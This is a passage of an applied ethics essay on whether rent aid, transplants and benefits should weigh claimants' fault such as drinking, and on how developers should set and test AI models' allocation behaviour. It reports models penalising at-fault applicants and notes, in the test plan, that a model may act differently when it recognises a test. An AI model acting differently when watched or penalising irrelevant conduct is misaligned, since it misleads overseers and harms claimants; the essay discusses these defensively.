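Judging responsibility can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Wolff (1998), in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, considers someone who cannot find work when jobs are plentiful. If benefits exclude people who choose not to work, he has to prove that he tried and failed, which means convincing first himself and then an official that nobody wants to employ him. Wolff accepts that it is fair to hold people responsible for their choices, but argues that collecting the evidence can destroy self-respect, which gives a society reason to prefer unconditional benefits.

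Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, defends luck egalitarianism against this objection. She argues that people feel shame only if they believe they lack a quality they need in order to have value as a person. In an ideal egalitarian society, she says, nobody would believe that a person's value depends on natural talents that employers will pay for, so people would not be ashamed to reveal that they lacked them.

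Firth limits the reply to natural talents and an ideal society. It may work there, but it doesn't help Mark, who lives in a town where people do look down on drinkers. To show that he had little control over his drinking, he might have to tell the charity about a violent childhood or a psychiatric diagnosis. He might find this easier to type into a form for a program than to say to an official, but officials could still read it later.

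### The argument from public consent

Some people would count fault even if they doubted that it mattered morally, because aid depends on the people who pay for it. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Taxpayers and donors can withdraw their support.
2. They will withdraw it if they come to believe that the money goes to people who don't deserve it.
3. They judge who deserves it largely by control and effort.
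4. So a programme that ignores control and effort will eventually lose its funding, and the people in greatest need will suffer most.

The survey experiments on unemployment benefits support step 3, but they do not test step 2, which is harder to establish. A person who would cut Mark's benefit might still vote to keep the programme that pays it. Public opinion about rationing is also more varied than the argument suggests. In *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, Cookson and Dolan cite research using small-group discussions, in which the public seemed to support a combination of meeting need, maximising benefit and treating people equally.

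#### Prejudiced majorities

The most obvious objection is that the public may be prejudiced. Seattle's dialysis committees in the 1960s judged patients partly by social worth, favouring parents and churchgoers. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) cites a critique that called the Pacific Northwest no place for a Thoreau with kidney failure. Henry David Thoreau, the American writer, was unmarried and lived for two years in a cabin by a pond.

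A defender could answer that programmes should discard the prejudiced part of public opinion and follow the rest. This has a precedent in moral philosophy, where Cohen endorses John Rawls's view that the pleasure people take in discriminating against others should count for nothing in deciding what is just.

In practice, though, prejudice can be hard to separate from a judgment about control. In the British sanctions study, many answers about the council-estate claimant mentioned only laziness, so it would be hard to tell which of them were prejudiced.

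#### Consent to rules

Another objection is that the public has not consented to a penalty that appears only in a model's scores. By contrast, a legislature can debate a rule that denies unemployment benefit to people dismissed for misconduct, newspapers can report it, and voters can demand its repeal. Persad and colleagues argue that a legitimate system for allocating treatment must be open to public understanding, discussion and revision, and that one that conceals its principles to avoid complaints may fail this test.

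A charity might reply that its donors trust the staff to use their judgment, including on considerations the rules don't mention. This is partly right, since no list of rules anticipates every case. But the donors know roughly whom they are trusting, and they can ask the trustees why Mark got nothing. If the trustees think drinking should count, they can also write it into the criteria and see whether donors and applicants object.

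Public consent is therefore a better argument for written rules about conduct than for unwritten penalties. But a majority can openly adopt a cruel rule, so public consent does not show that a written rule is just.

### The argument from equal treatment in medicine

Doctors have had to choose between patients for decades, and their rules are a useful comparison. They often allocate goods they cannot divide, such as organs. Persad and colleagues argue that for such goods, treating people equally means giving them equal chances, and then ask which differences between patients justify unequal chances.

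They assess eight principles and distinguish insufficient principles, which leave out something relevant, from flawed ones, which count something irrelevant. A good system can include insufficient principles but not flawed ones. The last column below shows how each principle would apply to a patient with a history of heavy drinking.

| Principle | Assessment by Persad and colleagues | Does past drinking count? |
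|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Include | No |
| First come, first served | Exclude | No |
| Sickest first | Exclude | No |
| Youngest first | Include | No |
| Save the most lives | Include | No |
| Prognosis (years of life gained) | Include | If it predicts a worse result |
| Instrumental value (future usefulness) | Include only in some public health emergencies | If the patient refuses to change |
| Reciprocity (past contribution) | Include only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses | Yes |

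Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel reject first come, first served because it favours people who are well informed, can travel quickly and don't have to arrange childcare. They reject sickest first because a patient who is less ill today may be worse off in the long run. They propose the complete lives system, which gives the highest priority to people aged roughly 15 to 40 and also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved. It uses lotteries between patients who are roughly equal.

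The drinking would count as a fault in itself only under the principle of reciprocity. Its supporters say that people who looked after their health have reduced the burden on everyone else and should get something in return. Persad and colleagues accept that past organ donors may deserve priority, since they made a serious sacrifice and there are too few donors. They object to rewarding a healthy lifestyle, partly because hospitals would have to investigate how patients had lived, which would be slow, intrusive and demeaning.

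Anderson reaches a similar conclusion about livers. If an alcoholic would gain more years from a liver than an innocent patient with hepatitis, she would give it to the alcoholic. She also asks whether a patient who smoked would deserve a heart more than one who ate fatty food and never exercised. She thinks the state should not make gravely ill people compete over who has led the better life.

#### Punishing and predicting

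A hospital that refuses to punish patients for drinking can still give drinkers lower priority if it expects them to do worse. But doctors who disapprove of a patient may present their disapproval as a prediction of a poor outcome. Persad and colleagues report similar concealment, in which physicians wrongly classed patients' other illnesses as medical reasons against a transplant when they were really rationing by prognosis.

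Two checks would help to tell whether a patient's lower priority reflects a forecast or a punishment. A forecast should have the same effect whatever the cause of the risk, so a drinker with a 30 percent risk of losing a new liver should lose no more priority than someone with the same risk from an inherited disease. The patient's priority should also change with the evidence. If a year of sobriety halves the risk but the priority does not change, something other than the forecast is keeping it low.

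These principles do not transfer directly to rent aid. Persad and colleagues designed their system for life-saving treatments that are always scarce, and they warn against applying it to health care as a whole. Unlike a heart for transplant, which only one patient can receive, money can come from another budget or donor.

### The argument from evidence

All these arguments depend on the decision-maker knowing whether the claimant had control, which is often not the case in an aid application. A short file may record that an employer dismissed Mark for drinking, because employers write such reasons down. It is much less likely to mention that he had been on a waiting list for treatment, or that his supervisor had wanted to get rid of him anyway. Hosseini and colleagues found that models judged patients far more leniently when the patients hadn't known the risks of their habit, but a real file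 seldom records what people knew.

The risk of error also depends on how common real fault is. Suppose 100 applicants mention drinking, and 30 of them could reasonably have avoided the trouble it caused. A reader who judges this correctly 80 percent of the time in both groups would rightly penalise 24 of the 30, but would also penalise 14 of the other 70. More than a third of the penalties (14 out of 38) would fall on people who were not to blame.

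However, uncertainty about a factor is not always a reason to ignore it. Rawls argued that rewarding effort is impracticable, because natural ability makes some people readier to try and nobody can measure how much of their effort is due to it. Cohen replies that this difficulty does not justify a reward of exactly zero, since policy could set one between nothing and the full amount, for instance through taxation. By the same reasoning, a charity unsure how much control Mark had could impose a partial penalty.

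Deducting an average penalty from everyone makes more sense for a tax system than for a single grant. For example, the right penalty might be $150 for applicants who had control over their need and nothing for those who did not, with the two groups equally common but impossible to tell apart. A charity that deducts $75 from everyone would then deduct the right total but give every applicant the wrong amount. The applicants who had no control would each lose $75 and have no way to show that they shouldn't.

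The charity could make the judgment more reliable by gathering more evidence, but that would be more intrusive, requiring the questions that Anderson finds disrespectful and the disclosures that worry Wolff. An unemployment hearing partly avoids this trade-off because the referee investigates only why the job ended, and the claimant can answer the employer's account. A model scoring a letter doesn't investigate a limited question or give the applicant a chance to respond.

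### A liver, then the rent

Ray and Nina are both 50 and need a liver transplant, but only one liver is available. Ray's liver is failing. He drank heavily in his thirties, was sober for years, and relapsed after his wife died. Nina needs a transplant because a blood transfusion gave her hepatitis. She also has heart disease, so doctors expect her to live only another 8 years with the new liver. They expect Ray to live another 12 years with it if he stays sober, but only 2 if he starts drinking again.

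If *p* is the chance that Ray relapses, his expected gain in years is

12 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 12 − 10*p*

This is more than Nina's 8 years if *p* is below 40 percent. On prognosis alone, Ray should get the liver if his risk is 20 percent, and Nina should get it if his risk is 60 percent. Neither decision requires blaming Ray. If the two expected gains were nearly equal, Persad and colleagues would allow a lottery.

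A strict luck egalitarian who held Ray responsible for his illness would choose Nina whatever the forecast. Arneson would weigh Ray's responsibility against the benefit, but he doesn't say how. Suppose the hospital takes a quarter off Ray's expected years because he is partly responsible. Ray then gets the liver only if 0.75 × (12 − 10*p*) is more than 8, which means his risk of relapse must be below about 13 percent. If the risk is between 13 and 40 percent, he would lose the liver, and probably his life, because of a discount that sounds modest.

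The transplant team can interview Ray, test his blood and read years of medical records, so it has fairly good evidence for a forecast. It has much weaker evidence about whether he could have resisted drinking in the months after his wife's death. On public consent, people could at least challenge a published rule that every candidate must complete a period of sobriety, but they could not challenge a surgeon's private dislike of drinkers. The forecast seems to measure what matters here, and the case for lowering Ray's priority further because of blame is weak.

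Suppose Ray gets the liver, misses five months of work and falls a month behind with his rent. He applies to the charity, and his letter explains the transplant and the drinking. The responsibility argument is harder to apply here, because the drinking led to the illness, the illness to the lost wages and the lost wages to the arrears, with other causes at every step. If the hospital had already marked him down for drinking and the charity did the same, it would be penalising him again for the same relapse. Anderson's proposal to rescue people first and fine them later has the advantage that a fine is imposed once and has a fixed limit.

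The charity has no rule about drinking, so its donors have not agreed to a penalty for it. Its evidence is also far weaker than the hospital's, perhaps two sentences in Ray's own words. The charity may reasonably ask whether the grant will save his tenancy. If it is worried that he will spend the money on alcohol, it can pay the landlord directly, a precaution with no equivalent in a transplant. The charity therefore has less basis for a deduction for fault than the hospital did, even though the lower stakes might make one seem more acceptable.

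### The same judgment in thousands of files

When caseworkers disagree about whether drinking should count against an applicant, Ray's chances depend on who reads his letter. That is unfair, but a strict caseworker affects only some applicants. If one model handles 10,000 files, with the same accuracy and share of people at fault as in the earlier example, it will wrongly penalise 1,400 people. Human readers with the same accuracy would make as many mistakes, but the model's are more likely to fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people, such as those whose relapse followed a bereavement they didn't mention. If the hospital, the housing office and the charity all use that model, those people will lose out at all three.

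A consistent penalty is also, in effect, a policy. If a model gives 2,000 applicants who drink $150 less each, it moves $300,000 away from them, a decision the trustees would normally expect to debate. The objection that consent applies to rules is therefore stronger against a model than against a single caseworker who is occasionally severe. But a consistent penalty is also easier to find and remove. Trustees can test one model with a few hundred letters and change its instructions the same afternoon, whereas retraining fifty caseworkers could take months and might not work.

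Applicants would adapt as well. Advisers who handle many claims could learn which explanations a model rewards and tell applicants to mention, say, counselling. An applicant who wrote candidly without an adviser would do worse, even if their conduct had been the same.

Models make it cheap to investigate whether people are to blame for their need. Anderson points out that, on some luck egalitarian views, a post office could justly admit the guide dogs of people born blind but turn away those of drivers who lost their sight through their own carelessness. She says such a system would no doubt cost too much to run, but that this has no bearing on whether it would be just. Yet the expense has protected people from having officials examine every bad decision behind their need. A model can search each file for signs of fault at almost no extra cost, so an agency that doesn't want those judgments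 made can no longer rely on the expense to prevent them.

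## What behaviour developers should aim for and how to test it

An agency that doesn't want a model to look for fault has to tell it not to, and the company that trains the model has to make sure it complies. Both need to know what the model should do instead.

Suppose Mark's and Paul's files reach the rent charity's model when the fund has $1,000 left, which is one month's rent for either man. The charity helps tenants in the town who have a monthly income below $2,000 and a letter from their landlord. Each man now earns $1,500 a month from part-time work. In his own letter, Mark admits that he lost his old job for drinking, and he doesn't thank anyone. His bank statement shows a $600 deposit from his sister, which he describes as a loan for car repairs.

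A developer could train the model to decide as the public would, to apply only the charity's rules, to treat the men equally, to consider only their need, or to leave the choice to a person.

### Matching public judgments

Judging by the survey experiments, most people would give Paul the money, so a model that decided as they would would do the same. The best argument for aiming to match most people's decisions is that the money comes from donors or taxpayers, and a software company has no better claim than they do to say what is fair. Nowak (2026) argues similarly in *AllotNet* that a rule written in code should reflect the judgment of many cultures rather than the preference of whoever wrote it.

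But the public is divided. Suppose 60 percent of people would choose Paul and 40 percent Mark. A model that follows the majority chooses Paul every time such a pair comes up, even though many people disagree. If the model instead reproduces the split, it chooses Mark four times in ten, and chance decides which man gets the aid. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing the human decision-maker several plausible recommendations and how often people would make each one.

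Training can even produce a rule that few people hold. Developers often train models on comparisons in which people say which of two answers they prefer. Nowak cites a 2023 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues about people who judge by different standards when the data doesn't record which standard each person used. In that situation the usual method ranks options by the equivalent of a Borda count, a voting system that gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. Add a third tenant, Ivy, and suppose 100 people rank the three like this:

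| Voters | Ranking | Points for Paul | Points for Mark | Points for Ivy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Paul, Mark, Ivy | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | Mark, Ivy, Paul | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Mark gets the rent when all three apply, although 60 of the 100 would choose Paul over either rival. If Ivy withdraws, Paul beats Mark by 60 to 40 and gets the rent instead, even though Ivy was nobody's first choice.

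The main problem with aiming to match public judgments is that the model would also copy the public's prejudices, such as its harsher treatment of claimants from council estates. Better data would only make the model copy them more accurately.

#### Fine-tuning on kidney choices

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples, can move a model towards human choices. Dickerson and colleagues used decisions from 132 people, who each judged 40 pairs of kidney patients described by age, drinking and number of dependants. They trained four open models on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in all, and tested how well the models predicted the last ten. In one version people had to choose a patient, and in the other they could flip a coin instead.

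| | Forced choice: before | Forced choice: after | Coin flip allowed: before | Coin flip allowed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Before training, the models scored only a little above the 50 percent expected from random guessing on forced choices. Training raised scores by up to about 20 points, a large gain for so few examples. But a decision tree, a simple chain of if-then questions fitted to the same data, did about as well as the best language model, so predicting choices from three facts alone doesn't require a language model. The test choices also came from the same 132 people as the training choices, so the experiment doesn't show how well the training would carry over to other people, or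 to letters.

Before fine-tuning, these models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did. Fine-tuning on human choices brought them close to the human rate by teaching them to give drinking more weight. That is an improvement only if developers should be aiming to match human choices.

The models learned less about when to flip a coin. None of them chose the coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they chose it fairly often, but more than 60 percent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped.

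#### A readable model of human choices

Nowak released AllotNet in November 2026 as an attempt to learn allocation judgments in a form that people can inspect. It takes each option in a humanitarian dilemma as 15 numbers instead of reading letters: seven for ethical criteria, five for the kind of person who would benefit, one for how close that person is to the chooser, and two that mark the options of refusing everyone or splitting the budget.

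The model contains eight sets of weights, each representing one moral outlook. A component called the gate uses the chooser's circumstances, such as country and language, to estimate how much of each outlook applies. In outline,

score of an option = sum over outlooks of (share of the outlook × its weights × the option's 15 numbers) + 0.3 × correction

chance of choosing an option = e^score / sum of e^score over all the options

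The correction comes from a small neural network. The core of the model is a table of 120 numbers, with 15 weights for each of the eight outlooks. The whole model has 23,550 parameters, while the smallest language model in the kidney experiment has about 4 billion.

The system gives favouritism towards people like oneself its own weight, so it can measure that favouritism and then switch it off, along with the five weights for kinds of beneficiary, before scoring real households. This is a technical version of the proposal to discard the prejudiced part of public opinion and keep the rest. It probably works only for prejudice that enters through those weights. People who read a council-estate address as a sign of laziness would express their bias through a judgment about conduct, which would remain after the group weights were switched off. Outsiders can't check whether any of the seven criteria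 would capture this bias, because Nowak is withholding the criteria's names under an embargo until August 2030 to avoid influencing participants.

The model has used no real judgments so far. Nowak invented a population with known moral views, generated 104 million answers from it, and checked whether the model recovered those views. It passed all 16 checks, though Nowak describes two of them as weaker than their titles suggest. This is good evidence that the method can find the kinds of patterns Nowak planned for, but it is not evidence about what people think. At the time of writing, the human study had collected 206 responses from 12 people, all in internal testing.

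The system's planner builds a queue for human review and never rejects anyone. But it orders the queue by how much need each dollar would remove, and Nowak reports that this order differs from the order of need. A family whose problems are expensive to solve could therefore score high on need and still be near the bottom of the queue when the money runs out.

### Applying the programme's rules

Mark's drinking and manners don't matter under the charity's rules, although his drinking would be legally relevant to a claim for unemployment benefit.

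OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives developers a reason to prefer this target. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Written rules also let Mark find out why he lost, and the trustees can change them.

A model can follow the wording of a rule and still get the case wrong. If the loan from Mark's sister counts as income, his income this month is $2,100, which puts him over the limit. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, worth 370 rand (about $23) a month, had this problem on a national scale. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), one test of applicants' income was whether they had received any bank deposit, which could be a short-term loan or money they were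 holding for someone else.

The grant began with 16 million recipients and had 5.6 million by 2022, after new regulations made applications online-only and often made automated decisions final. Several things changed at once, so the deposit test can't account for all of that fall. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank checks. The government appealed.

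The South African system ran database checks. A language model could read Mark's explanation and recognise a loan, which is an advantage over a fixed check. But deciding whether to believe an explanation takes discretion, and sympathy can affect that decision. The model might accept a story from Paul but ask Mark, who drank, for proof of the same story. It would then be applying the income rule to both men, but more strictly to Mark.

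Rules also don't settle every case. Once the model accepts that the deposit is a loan, both men qualify, and the charity has no rule for choosing between them.

### Treating claimants equally, or by need alone

An equal split would give each man $500, and both landlords might still evict. Drawing lots for the full $1,000 would save one tenancy for certain. When a smaller amount doesn't solve the problem, a lottery does more good than an equal split, and a model that splits money by default will waste some of it.

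This target is attractive because nobody has to judge whether Mark could have stopped drinking. Sorting by need would also avoid that judgment, but here Mark and Paul would tie unless the model treats the loan as a sign that Mark has family to fall back on and Paul doesn't.

Measuring need is hard for any method, as the figures Nowak collects show. In its rural evaluation, Togo's phone-data system missed 53 percent of the households it was meant to reach. A household survey score would have missed about 37 percent, but it would have required a national registry that Togo didn't have. Across 42 poverty programmes in 25 countries, none missed fewer than 44 percent. A model told to allocate aid by need alone would start from data of this quality.

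The bigger problem arises in programmes where conduct legally affects eligibility. A model that considered only need would recommend unemployment benefit for someone dismissed for proven misconduct, and its developer would in effect have overruled the legislature. Equality and need therefore work better for filling gaps in the rules than for replacing them.

### Passing the case to a person

The model could instead report that both men meet the conditions if the deposit is a loan, that a note from the sister would confirm that it is, and that the rules don't rank the two men. It could add that the charity might draw lots, ask a donor for another $1,000 or adopt a new criterion. A trustee would then decide and could answer to Mark for the decision.

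The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a longer wait for a human administrator, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful refusal. Many accepted some loss of accuracy for speed, but people on benefits were much more reluctant than others.

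People who were not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients understood non-recipients' views better. This is also a reason to be cautious about matching public opinion, because a majority that misjudges what recipients will accept may misjudge other things about them.

The choices were hypothetical, and the AI option usually came with extra mistakes, so some of the resistance was to the mistakes. But many British participants preferred human caseworkers even when the AI was just as fast and accurate. Mentioning a right of appeal to a person raised trust only slightly. Appeals could still correct many errors, and an agency should judge them by how many they correct. Beyond review after the event, the 13 food-aid recipients in APHSA's focus groups agreed that agencies should offer a clear way to opt out,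 and they wanted to know how and why an agency was using AI.

Leaving the decision to a human has drawbacks too. Eight weeks may be longer than Mark's landlord will wait, and the trustee who receives the file may look down on drinkers. The model also influences the outcome by choosing which cases to pass on. Amsterdam's Smart Check system, for example, sent welfare applications with high risk scores to staff for further scrutiny. It disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, and the city suspended it in 2025.

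The kidney experiment gives some idea of how badly a model might choose which files to refer to a person. Suppose 200 of 1,000 files raise a question that the rules don't settle. If the model misses 75 percent of these, and 60 percent of the files it refers didn't need a person, it refers 50 unclear files and 75 clear ones. Staff spend time on the clear ones, while the other 150 unclear files go through without review. The fine-tuned models in the experiment had slightly worse error rates than these, though hesitating between two patients is a different skill from noticing a gap in the rules, and a current model might be much better at it.

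### A default that combines them

No study has compared the four targets in use, so the choice between them rests on argument. Judging from the failures above, the most defensible default seems to be that a model applies the programme's written rules, ignores all other cues, and refers ties and ambiguous rules to a person without recommending a claimant. Trustees could also decide in advance to settle ties by lottery, in which case the model would only have to report the tie.

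Public opinion would still count when people write the rules. If the trustees adopted a penalty for drinking, the model would apply it, and Mark could read about it before he wrote his letter.

Such a default needs an exception for unlawful rules. If the trustees told the model to pay less to Nigerian tenants, it should refuse.

### What developers' documents ask for

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation.

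Under the Spec, OpenAI sets the outer limits, the organisation building an application directs the model within them, and users direct it within both. In an aid office, the programme's rules would arrive as the organisation's instructions, so the Spec fits the rule-based target fairly well. Mark would be neither the organisation nor the user, so his interests come in mainly through care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

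In the fairness section of the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details, and show no preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless the law or the context required it. Application builders could not override this section. In OpenAI's example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

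This rules out a lower grant for a Nigerian surname. It doesn't settle whether drinking is an irrelevant detail, because drinking is not a protected trait and reasonable people disagree about its relevance. The example is also easy, since it is a matched pair that differs only in a name, and most models in the aid audits already treated such pairs equally. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

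In a passage of the new version that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that people lose control over their own choices when a model secretly decides for them what they want or how society should develop. The model should raise considerations that people may have overlooked and let them decide. For the charity, that would mean telling the trustees that their income rule counts family loans as income, instead of quietly ignoring or applying the rule in Mark's case.

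Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. In aid work, a model that relies on its own judgment may be less likely to mistake a loan for income, but more generous to claimants who seem sympathetic. Lukk's audit found that both companies' models clearly penalised claimants for being at fault, so neither approach had removed these penalties by the time of that study.

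OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies also prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions about housing or essential government services without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review the output in some consumer-facing uses, including decisions about housing eligibility. Neither requirement prevents a reviewer from approving a ranking in which the model has already taken applicants' drinking into account.

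### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if a public authority, or someone acting for one, intends to use it to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. Triage systems for emergency patients are also high-risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Nowak points out that the benefits category covers a charity working on its own caseload only when it acts for a public authority, so a European rent charity might fall outside it.

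The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for an assessment and don't materially influence the decision, although a system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. An agency might argue that its summary tool only does preparation. That would be hard to defend if the summary opens with the applicant's drinking, because the choice of what to put first can influence the decision.

The Act has also banned social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. A single low score on Mark's rent application probably isn't social scoring, but a score shared between the hospital and the housing office might be.

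As passed in 2024, the Act required the high-risk duties on benefits and triage to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so an agency needs to check which date applies.

In the United States, the Food and Nutrition Act requires states to use staff hired under merit-system rules, in effect public employees, to certify households for SNAP. Consistent with this, APHSA said in August 2025 that SNAP policy did not allow AI to make decisions. The staffing requirement doesn't cover how an agency should check the flags, summaries and suggested questions that an employee sees before certifying a household.

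### A test plan

Testing starts with the rules. The agency lists the facts that each rule allows the model to consider, and treats every other detail in the file as something that should make no difference:

| Programme | Facts that may count | Details to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Rent charity | Residence in the town, income, landlord's letter | Drinking, tone, surname, old convictions |
| Unemployment benefit in Colorado | Past earnings, why the job ended | Tone, surname, address, drinking outside work |
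| Medicaid work requirement | Qualifying activities, exemptions such as medical frailty | Gratitude, accent or dialect, what caused the illness |

Developers should also test the facts that the model is allowed to consider. For example, raising Mark's income above the limit should change the result. The most revealing letters will probably combine an unclear fact with an irrelevant one. The charity could include the sister's deposit in every letter and the drinking in half of them, then count how often the model treats the money as a loan in each group.

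#### Deciding how small an effect matters

The charity has to choose a margin before it sees any results. Suppose it decides that no irrelevant detail should change the average grant by more than $25, and that grants have a standard deviation of $200. If a detail truly has no effect, the number of letters *n* needed in each version for an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect is within the margin is roughly

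n = 2 × 200² × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 25² ≈ 1,100

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly passing a biased model to 5 percent, and the 1.28 comes from the 80 percent chance of success.

Sending the same letter in both versions requires a smaller sample, because most of the variation between grants usually comes from the stories. If the stories account for three quarters of the variance, about 275 matched pairs are enough, provided each pair comes from a different story.

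Repeated runs would show how much an applicant's result depends on chance. The charity could run 100 of the letters through the model ten times each and count how many receive a grant in some runs and a refusal in others.

#### Formats and disguises

Tests should give the model the same task it will do in service, with the real instructions and complete files. If the charity will use the model to rank applicants, a test that only has it rate them one by one could miss a problem that appears when it ranks them, as the audits of names suggest. Testing several formats is still worthwhile because staff may later use the tool in other ways.

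Most of the files should be in batches that don't look like tests, because the model may behave differently when a test is obvious. OpenAI now tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation, but testers shouldn't rely on models following that instruction.

The charity can check whether the test detects disparities by planting some. It could secretly subtract $50 from grants to one invented group and see whether the analysts notice. It could also edit some summaries to mention the drinking first, because a method that detects differences in dollars may still miss differences in emphasis.

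#### Comparing with caseworkers

Caseworkers should decide a sample of the files the model was given, under the same rules. Their decisions show whether the model would be an improvement, though they aren't a standard of correctness. If an applicant's drinking lowers the award by $30 when the model decides and by $90 when caseworkers do, rejecting the model could leave applicants worse off.

They also notice things that a score doesn't measure. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency and ran language models on caseworkers' notes to track families' progress. The tools could signal progress and departures from the plan, but they failed to detect the case trajectories that required judgment based on social work training, where staff wanted help most. Moon and colleagues also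 cite earlier child welfare risk tools that used a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict maltreatment. Cooperativeness is another form of the attitude criterion, so a test of gratitude and tone should look for it in any risk score.

#### Auditing the whole workflow

A test of the model's own scores misses what happens when staff act on its output. The charity could divide caseworkers at random into three groups. One reads the full file, another reads only the model's summary, and the rest read both. Every group sees some files with the drinking and some without. Suppose these are the results:

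| What caseworkers read | Average reduction in grant when the file mentions drinking |
|---|---|
| Full file | $40 |
| Summary only | $110 |
| Both | $85 |

These invented figures would mean that the summary adds $70 to a penalty that caseworkers already apply, and that access to the full file removes only part of the increase. A likely cause would be that busy people read the summary first and skim the rest. The charity could look for the reason in the summaries by counting how often they mention the drinking and how often they mention favourable facts, such as the year of sobriety or the eleven years of good service.

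The same approach works for flags and follow-up questions, but the outcomes to count are how long the applicant waits, how many documents the office requests and how many people give up before a decision. The last count matters because a comparison of awards leaves out people who give up.

Dickerson and colleagues recommend that organisations log and review the cases where a model declines to decide, and monitor how its behaviour shifts when the instructions or the model change. For the charity, that means keeping the test letters private and running them again after every update. It should also send a trustee a random sample of the files the model didn't refer, since reviewing only the referred files wouldn't show what the model missed.
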